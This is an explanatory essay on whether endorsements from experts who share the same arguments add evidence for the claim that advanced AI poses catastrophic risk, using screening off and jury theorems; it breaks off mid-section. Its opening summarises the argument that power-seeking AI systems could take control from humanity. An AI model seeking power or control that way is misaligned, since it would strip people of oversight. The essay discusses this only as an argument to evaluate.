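# Whether agreement from people who share the same arguments adds evidence about AI risk

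## What the question is, and the probability it needs

When several people believe the same thing, their agreement is usually some evidence that it is true, but how much depends on how they came to agree. Twenty witnesses who each watched a robbery from a different window provide much stronger evidence than twenty people who all read about it in one newspaper. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what people should believe given what others believe, deals with problems of this kind. They have become practical in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), where many prominent researchers accept that advanced AI, as companies now develop it, poses a serious risk of catastrophe. This report calls that proposition the risk claim.

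### A reader and a list of names

A reader who meets the argument for the risk claim for the first time will find roughly these steps. Companies will probably become able to build AI systems that plan and act towards long-term goals with great skill, and they have strong incentives to do so. Building such systems with goals that match what people want is much harder than building ones whose goals do not match but which still look attractive to use. A system with long-term goals has reason to acquire power, because power helps with almost any goal. Such systems could take control away from humanity, which would be a catastrophe. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out much the same steps.

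The reader thinks the argument over, finds some steps solid and others shaky, and gives the risk claim a probability of, say, 40%. She then reads the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) dates it to 30 May 2023. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many other scientists and public figures. Most of the scientists presumably know the argument she has just read. The question is whether their agreement should change her 40%, and by how much.

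She could find other lists. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Hinton joined a call in October 2025 to prohibit AI vastly more capable than humans until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely. A year later, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported on another letter. Hinton and Bengio signed all three documents, so adding the totals would count some people three times.

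Signing a statement also doesn't necessarily mean believing the risk claim. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sincerely sign the 2023 sentence, and someone who worries mainly about jobs or civil liberties could sign the 2025 one. To simplify the problem, suppose for now that everyone on the list considered the argument and accepted it. That acceptance is an endorsement, and the arguments and observations they all have in common are the shared evidence.

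### Odds, likelihood ratios and conditional independence

Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. To convert odds back, the probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

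An example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), illustrates both. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company usually eat at the same restaurants. The food is bad on one night in ten, so the odds of bad food start at 1 to 9. Bad food makes each of them seriously ill with probability 80%; on other nights, each falls ill with probability 10%. If the leading man is ill one evening, the likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, and the odds of bad food become 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. If the leading lady is ill too, multiplying by 8 again gives odds of 64 to 9, or 87.7%.

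The second multiplication is valid only because the two illnesses are conditionally independent. Two events are conditionally independent given some fact if, once that fact is known, learning whether one event happened doesn't change the probability of the other. If the company manager knows whether the food was bad, the leading lady's chance of illness is 80% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, whether or not the leading man is ill. But if the manager knows nothing about the food, learning that the leading man is ill raises her chance from 17% to 43%. Neither actor infected the other, but their illnesses are correlated because the food is a common cause, a factor that influences both.

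To apply this to endorsers instead of actors, suppose that 60% of people who consider the argument would endorse the risk claim if it were true, and 30% if it were false, so that each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2. (The figures are invented, and the point doesn't depend on them.) The reader's 40% is odds of 2 to 3. If ten endorsements are conditionally independent given the truth, she multiplies by 2 ten times, which gives 2,048 to 3, or more than 99.8%. If the ten people always reach the same verdict, their endorsements count as a single factor of 2, and she moves to 4 to 3, about 57%. If their agreement reflects only what she has already taken into account, she should stay at 40%. The right answer depends on how the opinions relate to one another and to what she has already considered.

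### Screening off

The last of those answers rests on an idea that Reichenbach called screening off. Let A be the claim at issue, B a piece of evidence for it, and C some further fact. As Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, sets out the conditions, C screens off B from A when

1. P(A | B) > P(A), that is, B on its own raises the probability of A; and
2. P(A | B and C) = P(A | C), that is, once C is known, B makes no further difference.

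Weatherson gives the example of a detective who dusts for fingerprints. Prints at the scene are evidence of guilt because they show that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there at the time of the crime, the prints add nothing to the case.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, gives a version with numbers. A garden sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the sidewalk is slippery for about nine of them. So if the sprinkler is on, the probability that the sidewalk is slippery is 90%. The sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore say 9%. Someone who knows that it is night and also that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, exactly as if they had never looked at the clock. Night matters only because it makes a running sprinkler more likely, and that is already settled. (For the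 first of Reichenbach's conditions to hold, the sprinkler must run less by day. If it never does, and night fills half of the twenty-four hours, the probability with no information at all is 4.5%, which nightfall doubles.)

Two small changes to the story show how screening off could fail for the list of names. Suppose first that dew also makes the sidewalk slippery at night. Then night affects the sidewalk by a route that doesn't pass through the sprinkler, so knowing that it is night is useful evidence about the sidewalk even to someone who can see the water running. Suppose instead that there is no dew, but the observer is looking through a fogged window and can't be sure whether the sprinkler is on. Then knowing that it is night helps her judge whether it is.

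In the list, A is the risk claim, B the endorsements and C the shared evidence. Few people would dispute the first condition, because the opinion of many AI researchers is surely some evidence to someone who knows nothing else. The dispute over the second condition depends on whether endorsers have any route to the truth other than the shared evidence, and on whether reading an argument tells a person how strong it is, in the way one knows a sprinkler is running.

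### Two causal pictures

If influences are drawn as arrows, the simplest diagram has an arrow running from the truth straight to each person's opinion. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) describes a jury that would fit this diagram, in which each juror has obtained a separate item of evidence about the crime and the items are independent of each other. Given the truth, one juror's vote then carries no information about another's. This independence is what allows the reader to multiply by 2 ten times.

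Dietrich and List argue that real juries work differently. In their diagram, one arrow runs from the truth to a single body of evidence, and an arrow runs from that evidence to each vote. All the jurors hear the same witnesses and watch the same defendant, but they can still disagree because they interpret what they saw differently. One juror may take a smile as a sign of innocence, while another takes it as a sign of guilt. Still, they learn about the crime only through the shared evidence.

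In the AI case, the "truth" is a set of facts about how advanced systems would behave and how well people could control them. Those facts affect the results of experiments, which incidents occur and whether the theoretical arguments are sound. People who write about the subject form their opinions from this evidence.

The two pictures differ when the truth is held fixed. Suppose the risk claim is false, but the shared evidence still has a 20% chance of favouring it. Suppose also that readers endorse the claim 90% of the time when the evidence favours it and 10% of the time when it does not. Any given reader then endorses it with probability 26%. But once one reader has endorsed it, the probability that the next one will rises to about 65%, because the first endorsement makes it likely that the evidence favours the claim. If the arrows ran directly from the truth to each opinion, the probability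 would stay at 26%. The opinions are therefore independent given the evidence but not given the truth, so each additional name can no longer be counted as a fresh factor of 2.

### Correlation without conversation

No one in that calculation talked to anyone else. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against inferring that votes are statistically independent because no voter influenced another. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing each other's votes, but they don't remove common causes. Voters may have seen the same evidence, or they may share a language, concepts or training that shapes how they look at any evidence. They may also share circumstances that are irrelevant to the question. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of a jury that sees more good in the defendant when the weather is sunny. A computer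 scientist in California and another in Beijing who have never communicated may still have read the same papers, learned the same methods and used the same chatbots.

Opinions can also be correlated because one person directly influences another. In November 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), Hinton described going to lectures by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested that AI systems could take control within eighteen months. Hinton called this terrifying and said he would pass it on to a group of government leaders. Insofar as Hinton was relaying Christiano's estimate, a listener who treats the two men as separate sources for it counts one source twice. Even given all the evidence the two share, their opinions would still be correlated, because part of the correlation comes from this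 influence. The double counting does not extend to Hinton's older worries, since in December 2024 he had already put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%.

### What an endorsement can convey

An endorsement may be a verdict on evidence that the reader already has. The endorser has been through the same steps and found that they hold. This is higher-order evidence, which bears directly on how well someone has judged the argument and only indirectly on the risk claim. If the reader worries that she has missed a flaw, or seen one where there is none, it is of some use to her to learn that a careful person judged the argument differently.

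Agreement may also hint at evidence that the reader does not have. The heads of the leading AI companies see their systems before the public does, and a signature from one of them could reflect unpublished results. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay also observed that the arguments someone presents are often only a small part of what convinced them. A reader who has judged the public argument perfectly could therefore still learn from the agreement, but she would have to guess how much unshared evidence is behind it.

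An endorsement may also reveal little except a fact about the endorser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects the reasons that signatories of the 2025 call gave. The actor Stephen Fry offered his own argument, that people could neither understand nor control such a power. Mark Beall reasoned that when AI researchers warn of extinction it is prudent to listen. That may well be sensible, but his signature shows whom he trusts, and a reader who has already counted the researchers should not count his signature as further evidence. Other signatures may reflect temperament, loyalty to friends or an employer's interests. If a person would have signed whether or not the risk claim was true, the signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds that the claim is true.

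Information about what experts believe can be useful even if it proves nothing about AI. The Center for AI Safety published its statement partly to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, which may make it easier for others to speak up.

### Three answers

Most real endorsements mix these ingredients, and the main disagreement is over whether an endorser's verdict adds anything when the reader has already weighed the same evidence. Weatherson describes the puzzle as one of double counting. Someone who has examined the evidence and formed a judgment seems to have two things supporting her conclusion, the evidence and the judgment. But the judgment came from the evidence, so it is odd to count both. Other people's judgments of that same evidence raise a similar difficulty.

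Yudkowsky's essay popularized the view that endorsements add almost nothing once a reader has fully understood and judged the argument, because she has already used what they pointed to. A second view comes from jury theorems, the mathematics of when majorities are likely to be right. On this view, agreement does add evidence because it helps to show what the shared evidence supports, but the quality of that evidence limits how confident the reader can become, however many people agree. A third view extends what the philosopher Adam Elga calls the Equal Weight View. It treats the reader's own verdict as one judgment among many, which deserves no more weight than the verdict of anyone she would have thought equally reliable before she looked at the argument.

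## The view that a judged argument leaves endorsements nothing to add

On the view that Yudkowsky's essay made popular, a reader who has thought the argument through and arrived at 40% should still say 40% after she reads the list of endorsers. The case for this view is that their opinions give her no evidence beyond what she already has from judging the argument. The view can look arrogant, since many people on the list know far more about AI than she does, but it doesn't require her to be cleverer than Hinton or Bengio.

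### Barry and Charles, David and Ernie

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky imagines that Barry, a famous geologist, tells a man called Arthur something counterintuitive about rocks, and Arthur gives it a probability of 90%. Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, makes an equally counterintuitive claim about rocks, and Arthur gives it 10%. Neither speaker offers reasons, so Arthur can judge the claims only by who makes them.

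David then makes a counterintuitive claim about physics and explains it in detail, with references. Ernie makes an equally counterintuitive claim, but his explanation relies on several leaps of faith. Each says he could not give anyone a better explanation. Arthur again assigns 90% to David's claim and 10% to Ernie's, this time from the explanations alone.

So far authority and argument seem to have the same effect. But suppose Arthur now asks for the missing information. Barry and Charles both produce full technical cases, which are equally good and have references that check out. David and Ernie turn out to have much the same credentials, whether strong or weak. Barry and Charles now differ only in authority, and David and Ernie only in argument. Yudkowsky thinks that David should keep a great advantage over Ernie, while Barry should have at best a minor one over Charles, provided that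 Arthur knows enough to follow the technical material.

The essay's title therefore refers to an asymmetry. Someone who fully knows an argument has very little left to learn from the speaker's authority, but would still want to hear the argument if they knew only how much authority the speaker had.

### The chain from truth to belief

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a causal chain. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts change their opinions when they see those arguments. ("In theory!" he adds.)

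truth → argument → expert belief

A person who knows only what the expert believes has to reason backwards along the chain. The belief suggests that good arguments exist, even if she has no idea what they are, and their existence suggests that the claim is true. A person who has the argument in front of her can skip the first of these inferences. Yudkowsky writes the result as

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

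This is the second condition for screening off, and the argument does here what the running sprinkler did in the earlier example.

Likelihood ratios show why the equation holds. Once the reader has taken the argument into account, the likelihood ratio of an expert's belief is

P(expert | argument, claim true) / P(expert | argument, claim false)

In the chain, experts respond to the argument and have no other access to the truth. An expert who looks at an argument of a given strength is therefore equally likely to accept it whether the claim is true or false. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the expert's acceptance doesn't change the odds. The same is true of a thousand experts, whether or not they talked to each other, as long as any conversations drew only on the argument.

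A person who knows only that an expert agrees with an argument can still learn from reading it, because experts sometimes accept weak arguments and reject strong ones. What she learns may change her view substantially in either direction.

In the comments under a companion essay, *Hug the Query*, someone asked Yudkowsky where he got such strong claims about the causal structure of scientific debate. He called them obvious first-order approximations, meant to describe how people should reason and not how they do. Giving a theory's supporters more authority would not make the theory true, he pointed out, so no arrow can run from expert belief back to truth. He also offered a fuller diagram:

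truth → argument → expert belief ← noise, bias

Noise and bias make an expert's belief a less reliable guide to the argument's quality, which matters a great deal to anyone relying on the expert. But they make no difference to a reader who has already judged the argument correctly. As Yudkowsky puts it, biased reasons for saying that the sun is shining don't make it dark outside. On this view, such a reader can ignore many attacks on endorsers along with the endorsements themselves. She doesn't need to know that one signatory is gloomy by temperament, or that another hopes to sell AI products.

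### Getting closer to the question

The main example in *Hug the Query* is the Wright brothers' claim that their plane would fly. Judged by authority alone, two bicycle mechanics who were good amateur physicists would lose to Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent physicists of the age. But if someone can follow the brothers' calculations, and Kelvin has only his incredulity to offer in reply, authority becomes much less relevant. Once that person sees the plane fly, the calculations are no longer needed for most purposes, and Kelvin's opinion isn't worth considering. Yudkowsky advises people to get as close as they can to the original question, since distant evidence adds no information once closer evidence screens it off.

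One commenter asked whether the flight illustrates screening off, or whether seeing a plane in the air just makes the claim so nearly certain that no further evidence could matter. The two explanations have different consequences for AI, and two cases from Muñoz's *Defeaters and Disqualifiers* (2018) help to separate them. In the first, a person is certain that a guru can speak only the truth, and the guru tells her that a wall is red. Looking at the wall adds nothing, because she is already certain of its color. In the second, Alice reports that Bob said something was true, and then produces the letter in which he said it. Even if Bob's word leaves plenty of room for doubt, Alice's report adds nothing to the letter, because it was only ever evidence of what Bob wrote. Muñoz says that counting both the report and the letter is double counting.

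A reader who puts the risk claim at 40% can't treat the argument for it as she would treat the guru. The argument has not settled the question, and no one has yet seen the equivalent of the flight, which would be either a catastrophe or a long record of very capable systems remaining under control. She can set the endorsements aside only if, like Alice's report, they add nothing to what she has already read for herself.

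### Evidence and the judgments people base on it

Weatherson raises a puzzle about double counting, and one answer is that evidence screens judgments. On this thesis, a rational person's judgment is evidence for her conclusion, both for herself and for others, but it adds nothing for anyone who already has the evidence behind it. Weatherson names this thesis but does not defend it. He argues against the opposite thesis, that judgments screen evidence, and later in his paper he treats the evidence and the judgment as two separate items in the claim's favour. So even if he refutes the opposite thesis, someone could still hold that the evidence and the judgment both count.

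If an endorser formed her opinion only from evidence the reader also has, a reader who adds the endorsement to that evidence counts the same evidence twice. With ten such endorsers, the reader would count it eleven times.

Kelly (2006) defends a similar position in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* by looking at people who disagree. He calls two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Philosophers who dispute whether free will is compatible with determinism are often in roughly this position. Those who think the two are compatible don't believe they have a secret argument that would convert their opponents.

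Kelly argues that once someone has thoroughly scrutinized the evidence and arguments on a question, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself tend to make it irrational for her to keep her belief. He accepts that she should often defer to people who are not her peers. If someone has all of her evidence and more, it makes sense to treat that person's beliefs as a sign of what the extra evidence shows, because she can't examine it herself. She should also give weight to the views of someone who has carefully studied what she has only skimmed, or who is free of a bias that she has. In each of these cases she is missing something, and Kelly thinks disagreement loses that kind of importance when she isn't.

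On this view, what matters is what the evidence supports. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* summarizes Kelly as claiming that a peer with the irrational view should defer to a peer with the rational one, and reports that Elga calls this the "right reasons" view. Kelly was writing about disagreement, but it would be strange to treat agreement differently, since a reader who has no reason to lower her 40% estimate when a peer disagrees would hardly have a reason to raise it when a peer agrees.

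This advice is hard to follow. Each of two disagreeing peers will normally think her own view is the rational one. The peer who has misread the evidence ought to change her mind, but the misreading may keep her from seeing her mistake. Kelly later shifted his position. In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010), he still rejects the idea that peers should simply split the difference, but defends what he calls the Total Evidence View, on which the rational response depends on all the considerations together, including the original evidence.

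### What the equation assumes

Yudkowsky's equation follows from his diagram, but it applies to a particular reader only if she meets two conditions. She must know the whole argument, which here means everything that connects the endorsers' beliefs with the truth. She must also have judged it correctly, because the equation concerns the argument's actual strength, not how strong it seems to her.

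Yudkowsky states both assumptions in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. Arthur can ignore Ernie's credentials only if Ernie's explanation covers every inference he made and all the support he relied on, including any authorities he listened to. If Arthur lacks the technical ability to process an argument, how much he believes it will depend heavily on who is speaking.

He also concedes that in practice no one can completely eliminate reliance on authority, partly because good authorities are more likely to know about any counterevidence. Hearing the evidence they considered doesn't tell the reader what else they looked for.

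Suppose, for example, that she would give the risk claim 50% if she were sure that nobody had refuted the argument, and 0% if somebody had. She thinks there is a one in five chance that the literature contains a refutation, so she gives the claim 40%. She then learns that an expert who would certainly know of any refutation accepts the claim. Her probability rises to 50%, even though the expert has given her no new argument. Agreement from a second expert who knows the same literature would not raise it further.

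Yudkowsky also concedes that people can seldom reduce an argument to pure mathematics, and that judging the strength of a step may require intuitions that take thirty years of experience to acquire. He says it is legitimate to give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But he reports finding a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, and says that in such a case the algebra outweighs Jaynes's authority.

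The two concessions correspond to the dew and the fogged window in the altered sprinkler story. If experts know of counterevidence, their opinions are connected to the truth by a path other than the written argument. If a step rests on trained intuition, the reader may have the whole argument and still not see clearly how strong it is.

The economist Robin Hanson, who made the comment that stated arguments are often a small part of what convinced someone, also had a broader objection. He wrote that people could present a full technical case to a sizeable group able to understand all of it in only a few rare technical areas, and that even there they seldom bother. If he is right, very few real speakers could honestly promise, as Ernie does, that they have given their entire case.

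*The problem of graceful deference* gives an example from AI safety. Its author recalls being asked, in about 2016, why they were working on decision theory, and answering with a long chain of reasoning from better theories of decision to ways of setting an AI's values. The author now wishes they had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that". A listener who judged the stated argument perfectly would still not have judged the main reason. But learning the main reason would only have given the listener another person whose reasons needed examining, not another argument. So Hanson's point doesn't always favour counting endorsements, because the unstated part of someone's case may be trust in a colleague rather than years of relevant experience.

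Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that people rarely give their full case, but replied that most people err in the other direction, tending to give authority too much credit when they can only partly evaluate an argument. Even experts, he said, follow the herd and miss mathematical errors. He thought it generally wiser to rely more on argument wherever possible. A commenter writing seventeen years later disagreed, arguing that large parts of the public now trust experts too little, and that popular cranks win debates partly because audiences wrongly believe they understand the technical arguments. A partial evaluation may miss a single flaw that ruins an argument.

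### A short proof and a long argument

The view is most convincing when the argument is a short proof. For example, two odd numbers always add up to an even number, because each is one more than an even number, so their sum is two even numbers plus 2, which is even. Someone who has followed this proof gains almost nothing from learning that every mathematician accepts the conclusion, because she knows the whole argument and is very unlikely to have misjudged it.

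The view remains fairly plausible even when another person disagrees. Weatherson discusses philosopher David Christensen's case of two friends who split a restaurant bill evenly, add a 20% tip, and work out their shares in their heads. One gets $42 and the other $45. In past disagreements, each was right equally often, so Christensen thinks the first friend should now have about equal confidence in the two answers. Weatherson finds this odd. If the bill was $70, each share is $35 plus a $7 tip, or $42. The first friend already has evidence that entails this answer.

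Even if we accept Christensen's starting point, a further check can make the disagreement matter much less. Suppose the odds are even after both friends announce their answers, and the first friend, who got $42, then redoes the sum on paper, a method that goes wrong once in a thousand times. If $42 is correct, the written sum will give that answer 99.9% of the time. If it's incorrect, the written sum will give it at most 0.1% of the time, assuming that the earlier mistake doesn't make the same mistake more likely on paper. Getting $42 again therefore moves the odds from even to at least 999 to 1 in favor of $42. The other friend's $45 still counts as evidence in principle, but one easy check has left it with almost no effect.

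The friends can find the line of the bill where one of them made a mistake, but readers who disagree about the risk claim can't do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the argument is simplified to five steps and the claim is true only if all five hold. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps hold. A reader who gives each step 83% arrives at about 39%, one who gives each 90% arrives at 59%, and one who gives each 75% arrives at 24%. Nobody could show that one of these readers made a mistake, because whether it is 75% or 90% likely that an AI system with long-term goals would try to gain power is a matter of judgment. Small differences in judgment compound over several steps.

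Even philosophers who think that people should trust clear evidence over their peers become more cautious with arguments of this kind. Weatherson says that someone who knows a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit should keep believing it holds four pieces, even if a peer insists on five. But on a complicated philosophical question with intricate and plausible arguments on each side, he says experience suggests that some modesty and deference can prevent foolish errors. Muñoz goes further and imagines an argument so long and complex that even someone who has followed it correctly to its conclusion should doubt herself, because she knows that she struggles with easier ones.

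A defender of the view could reply that a reader who doubts her own judgment should re-examine the argument instead of counting endorsements. If she is surprised that Hinton accepts a step she rejected, she can look up his reasons. If they are good, she can add them to the argument, and his endorsement then adds nothing further. This is sound advice for readers with enough time and ability. But Yudkowsky himself, in a comment under his essay, made an exception for global warming. He wrote that so many different observations bear on it that people who try to check them for themselves will do even worse than those who try to decide which authority to trust. Someone assessing the risk claim has to consider economics, machine learning, computer security and the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet. After much careful reading, she will have an estimate of the argument's strength, and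 she will know that other careful readers have reached different estimates.

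## The view that agreement adds evidence up to a ceiling

A careful reader who knows that other careful readers disagree with her has a reason to doubt her own reading of the argument for the risk claim. Their verdicts can help with that doubt even if they have no evidence she lacks. Most of them may have correctly judged a step she misjudged, so the more verdicts she hears, the better she can tell what the argument supports. But a good argument can still have a false conclusion. Checking the argument can't rule that out, however many people do it, so their agreement can add evidence only up to a ceiling.

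Jury theorems describe how often a majority is right, which differs from how confident one person should be after hearing what the majority thinks. Both quantities have ceilings, and these ceilings can be very different.

### Condorcet's theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. He considered a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the result, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and converges to 1. (The theorem compares groups of odd size, to avoid ties.)

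Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. With three voters, all three are right with probability 34.3% and exactly two are right with probability 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven voters, the majority is right 92% of the time, and with 101 it is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. The majority becomes more reliable because the share of voters who are right settles near 70%, well above half, as the group grows.

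The same reasoning works for voters who are right only 51% of the time, although they need a much larger group. Taken literally, the theorem would let people settle almost any factual question by polling enough voters who are slightly more accurate than chance. The encyclopedia entry suggests that philosophers might treat such theorems as arguments against their premises.

Moderate influence between voters does less damage than one might expect, although independence is the obvious premise to doubt because people talk to each other and follow leaders. *Jury Theorems* (2020), a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes a result about an opinion leader whom each of the other voters copies with some fixed probability. If voters are right 70% of the time when they judge for themselves, the majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right as long as each voter copies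 the leader less than about 29% of the time. Suppose the leader is wrong and each voter copies him one time in five. Each voter is then right with probability 80% × 70%, or 56%, so the majority of a large group will almost certainly be right despite him. If they copy him two times in five, the figure drops to 42%, and the majority will almost certainly be wrong when he is.

Dietrich and List observe that in most earlier work on dependence between voters, a group needed more members to become reliable than it would if votes were independent, but it could still get arbitrarily close to certainty as long as the votes were not too highly correlated. Shared evidence instead lowers the limit on how reliable the group can become, however many members it has.

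### Jurors who share their evidence

Dietrich and List imagine that the wind, against all odds, blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and that the jurors believe the hair could be there only if the person had been there too. Adding jurors would not help, because they would all be relying on the same hair.

Dietrich and List describe such cases using an ideal observer, who doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty but interprets the available evidence in the best possible way. This observer's verdict is the ideal reading. The evidence is misleading when the ideal reading is false, as it would be for the innocent person if nothing else in the case pointed to innocence.

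Their model makes three assumptions. The first two, taken from the earlier diagram of shared evidence, are that the truth affects the votes only through the evidence (common signal) and that the votes are independent given the evidence. The third is that, whatever the evidence is, each juror has a better than even chance of matching the ideal reading of it (competence given the evidence). That chance might be 95% when the evidence is overwhelming and only 55% when it is confusing.

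The model doesn't require every juror to notice all the evidence. One might miss the defendant's smile, as long as whatever the jurors do use belongs to the common body of evidence. The truth also doesn't have to cause the evidence. If a defendant bought a gun two days before the shooting, the purchase is evidence of guilt, but the crime can't have caused it. Dietrich and List show that their theorems still hold in such cases, provided that the evidence remains the only link between the truth and the votes. This matters for the risk claim, which is largely about the future. Companies' incentives and training methods are evidence about a catastrophe because they might help to cause one.

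Under the three assumptions, the probability that a majority is right converges, as the jury grows, to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For any fixed body of evidence, the jurors are independent and each is more likely than not to match the ideal reading, so Condorcet's reasoning applies with the ideal reading in place of the truth. The majority of a large enough jury will almost certainly match that reading. Such a majority is right exactly when the ideal reading is right, which is when the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors therefore removes errors in interpreting the evidence but not errors in the evidence itself.

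If *s* is the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and *m* is the probability that a majority matches the ideal reading, the probability that the majority is right is

*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *m*)

The second term covers cases where the majority misreads misleading evidence and so reaches the truth by luck. Suppose that *s* is 80% and each reader matches the ideal reading 70% of the time. A single reader is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is 62%. Larger groups are right more often, up to a limit.

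| Number of readers | Majority matches the ideal reading | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

If each reader had a 62% chance of being right and the readers were independent given the truth, as Condorcet assumed, the majority in a group of eleven would be right about 80% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 99%. When the readers share evidence, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many readers there are.

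Better readers approach this ceiling in smaller groups, but they don't raise it. If each reader matches the ideal reading only 55% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 71% of the time, and it takes about a thousand readers to get close to 80%. A single reader who always matches the ideal reading is right 80% of the time.

The ceiling disappears only if the evidence never misleads, as with the mathematical proofs discussed under the previous view. A valid proof from true premises can't have a false conclusion, so agreement among mathematicians who check one has no ceiling below certainty. If the proof is two hundred pages long, each reader could easily miss a mistake, so agreement among many careful checkers may add a great deal of evidence. Readers of the argument for the risk claim can also miss mistakes, but unlike with a valid proof from true premises, the conclusion could be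 false even if they all read it perfectly.

### When a larger crowd does worse

Dietrich and List assume that people are better than chance at interpreting whatever evidence they face. That assumption may be false, and the evidence may be misleading more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann cover both possibilities with a theorem about easy and hard problems.

On an easy problem, the evidence and other circumstances tend to lead people to the truth, and each person is right with some probability *p* above one half. On a hard problem, they tend to mislead people, and each person is right with probability 1 − *p*. For instance, a team of doctors has a hard problem if a pregnancy test gives a rare false negative. Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that people's opinions are independent once the truth and all the common causes of those opinions are fixed. The probability that a majority is right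 then converges to the proportion of problems that are easy as the group grows. Larger groups do better than smaller ones if most problems are easy, and worse if most are hard.

Suppose each person has a 70% chance of being right on an easy problem and a 30% chance on a misleading one, and only 40% of problems are easy. One person is right with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 46%. A majority of eleven is right 42% of the time, and this falls toward 40% as the group grows. Individuals sometimes get a misleading problem right through an oversight or an odd way of thinking, but the majority of a large group almost never does.

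Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a reason to think that most problems are easy. Someone who noticed that she was wrong more often than right could reverse all her opinions and be right more often than wrong. This is reassuring about subjects where people learn whether they were right, as a doctor who reads pregnancy tests eventually does. People who judge the risk claim have no comparable series of settled cases, so they could be wrong in the same direction for a long time without noticing.

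Even if most problems are easy, larger groups aren't always better. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that their result depends on easy problems helping people exactly as much as hard problems harm them. If instead 60% of problems are very easy (each person is right 90% of the time) and 40% are slightly hard (each person is right 40% of the time), one person picked at random is right on 70% of all problems. But a majority of 101 people is right on only about 61%, because it gets nearly all the hard problems wrong.

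The handbook chapter explains why assuming that people are better than chance on every problem conflicts with assuming that their opinions are independent. To make opinions independent, one has to hold fixed everything that influences several of them, including the evidence. Suppose the evidence is a security video in which the murderer happens to look exactly like the innocent defendant. A juror is then no longer likely to be right, and will perhaps get the case right only by not paying attention to the video. Independence is therefore plausible only within a specific case, where people may not be better than chance even if they plausibly are on average over many cases.

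The competence-sensitive theorem avoids the conflict with a weaker assumption, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call tendency to competence. It allows people to be worse than chance on some problems, but they must be 70% reliable at least as often as they are 30% reliable, 60% at least as often as 40%, and so on. The previous example breaks this rule, since people were 40% reliable on many problems and never 60% reliable. Under this assumption, if voters are equally competent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Its reliability converges to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

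"Circumstances" is broader than "evidence" because it also covers the shared concepts and methods that shape how people read the evidence. For example, if everyone in a field learned to think of AI systems as agents that pursue goals, they might all find the same weak step convincing, while a field that learned to think of AI as an ordinary software product might dismiss a strong one. In either case, a large majority could be wrong even when the ideal reading of the evidence is correct, so the ceiling on a majority's reliability can be lower than an ideal reader's reliability.

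Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared habit of thought makes each reader match the ideal reading only 30% of the time instead of 70%. The majority of a very large group then matches the ideal reading with probability 90%. If the evidence is not misleading 80% of the time, whether or not the readers have the habit, the majority is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, which is 74%. Adding more people with the same training would not bring the figure back to 80%, although adding people with different training might.

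### From the majority's reliability to one reader's credence

A reader deciding whether to believe the risk claim needs to know the probability that it is true, given how the endorsers voted. Dietrich and List also provide the formula for this.

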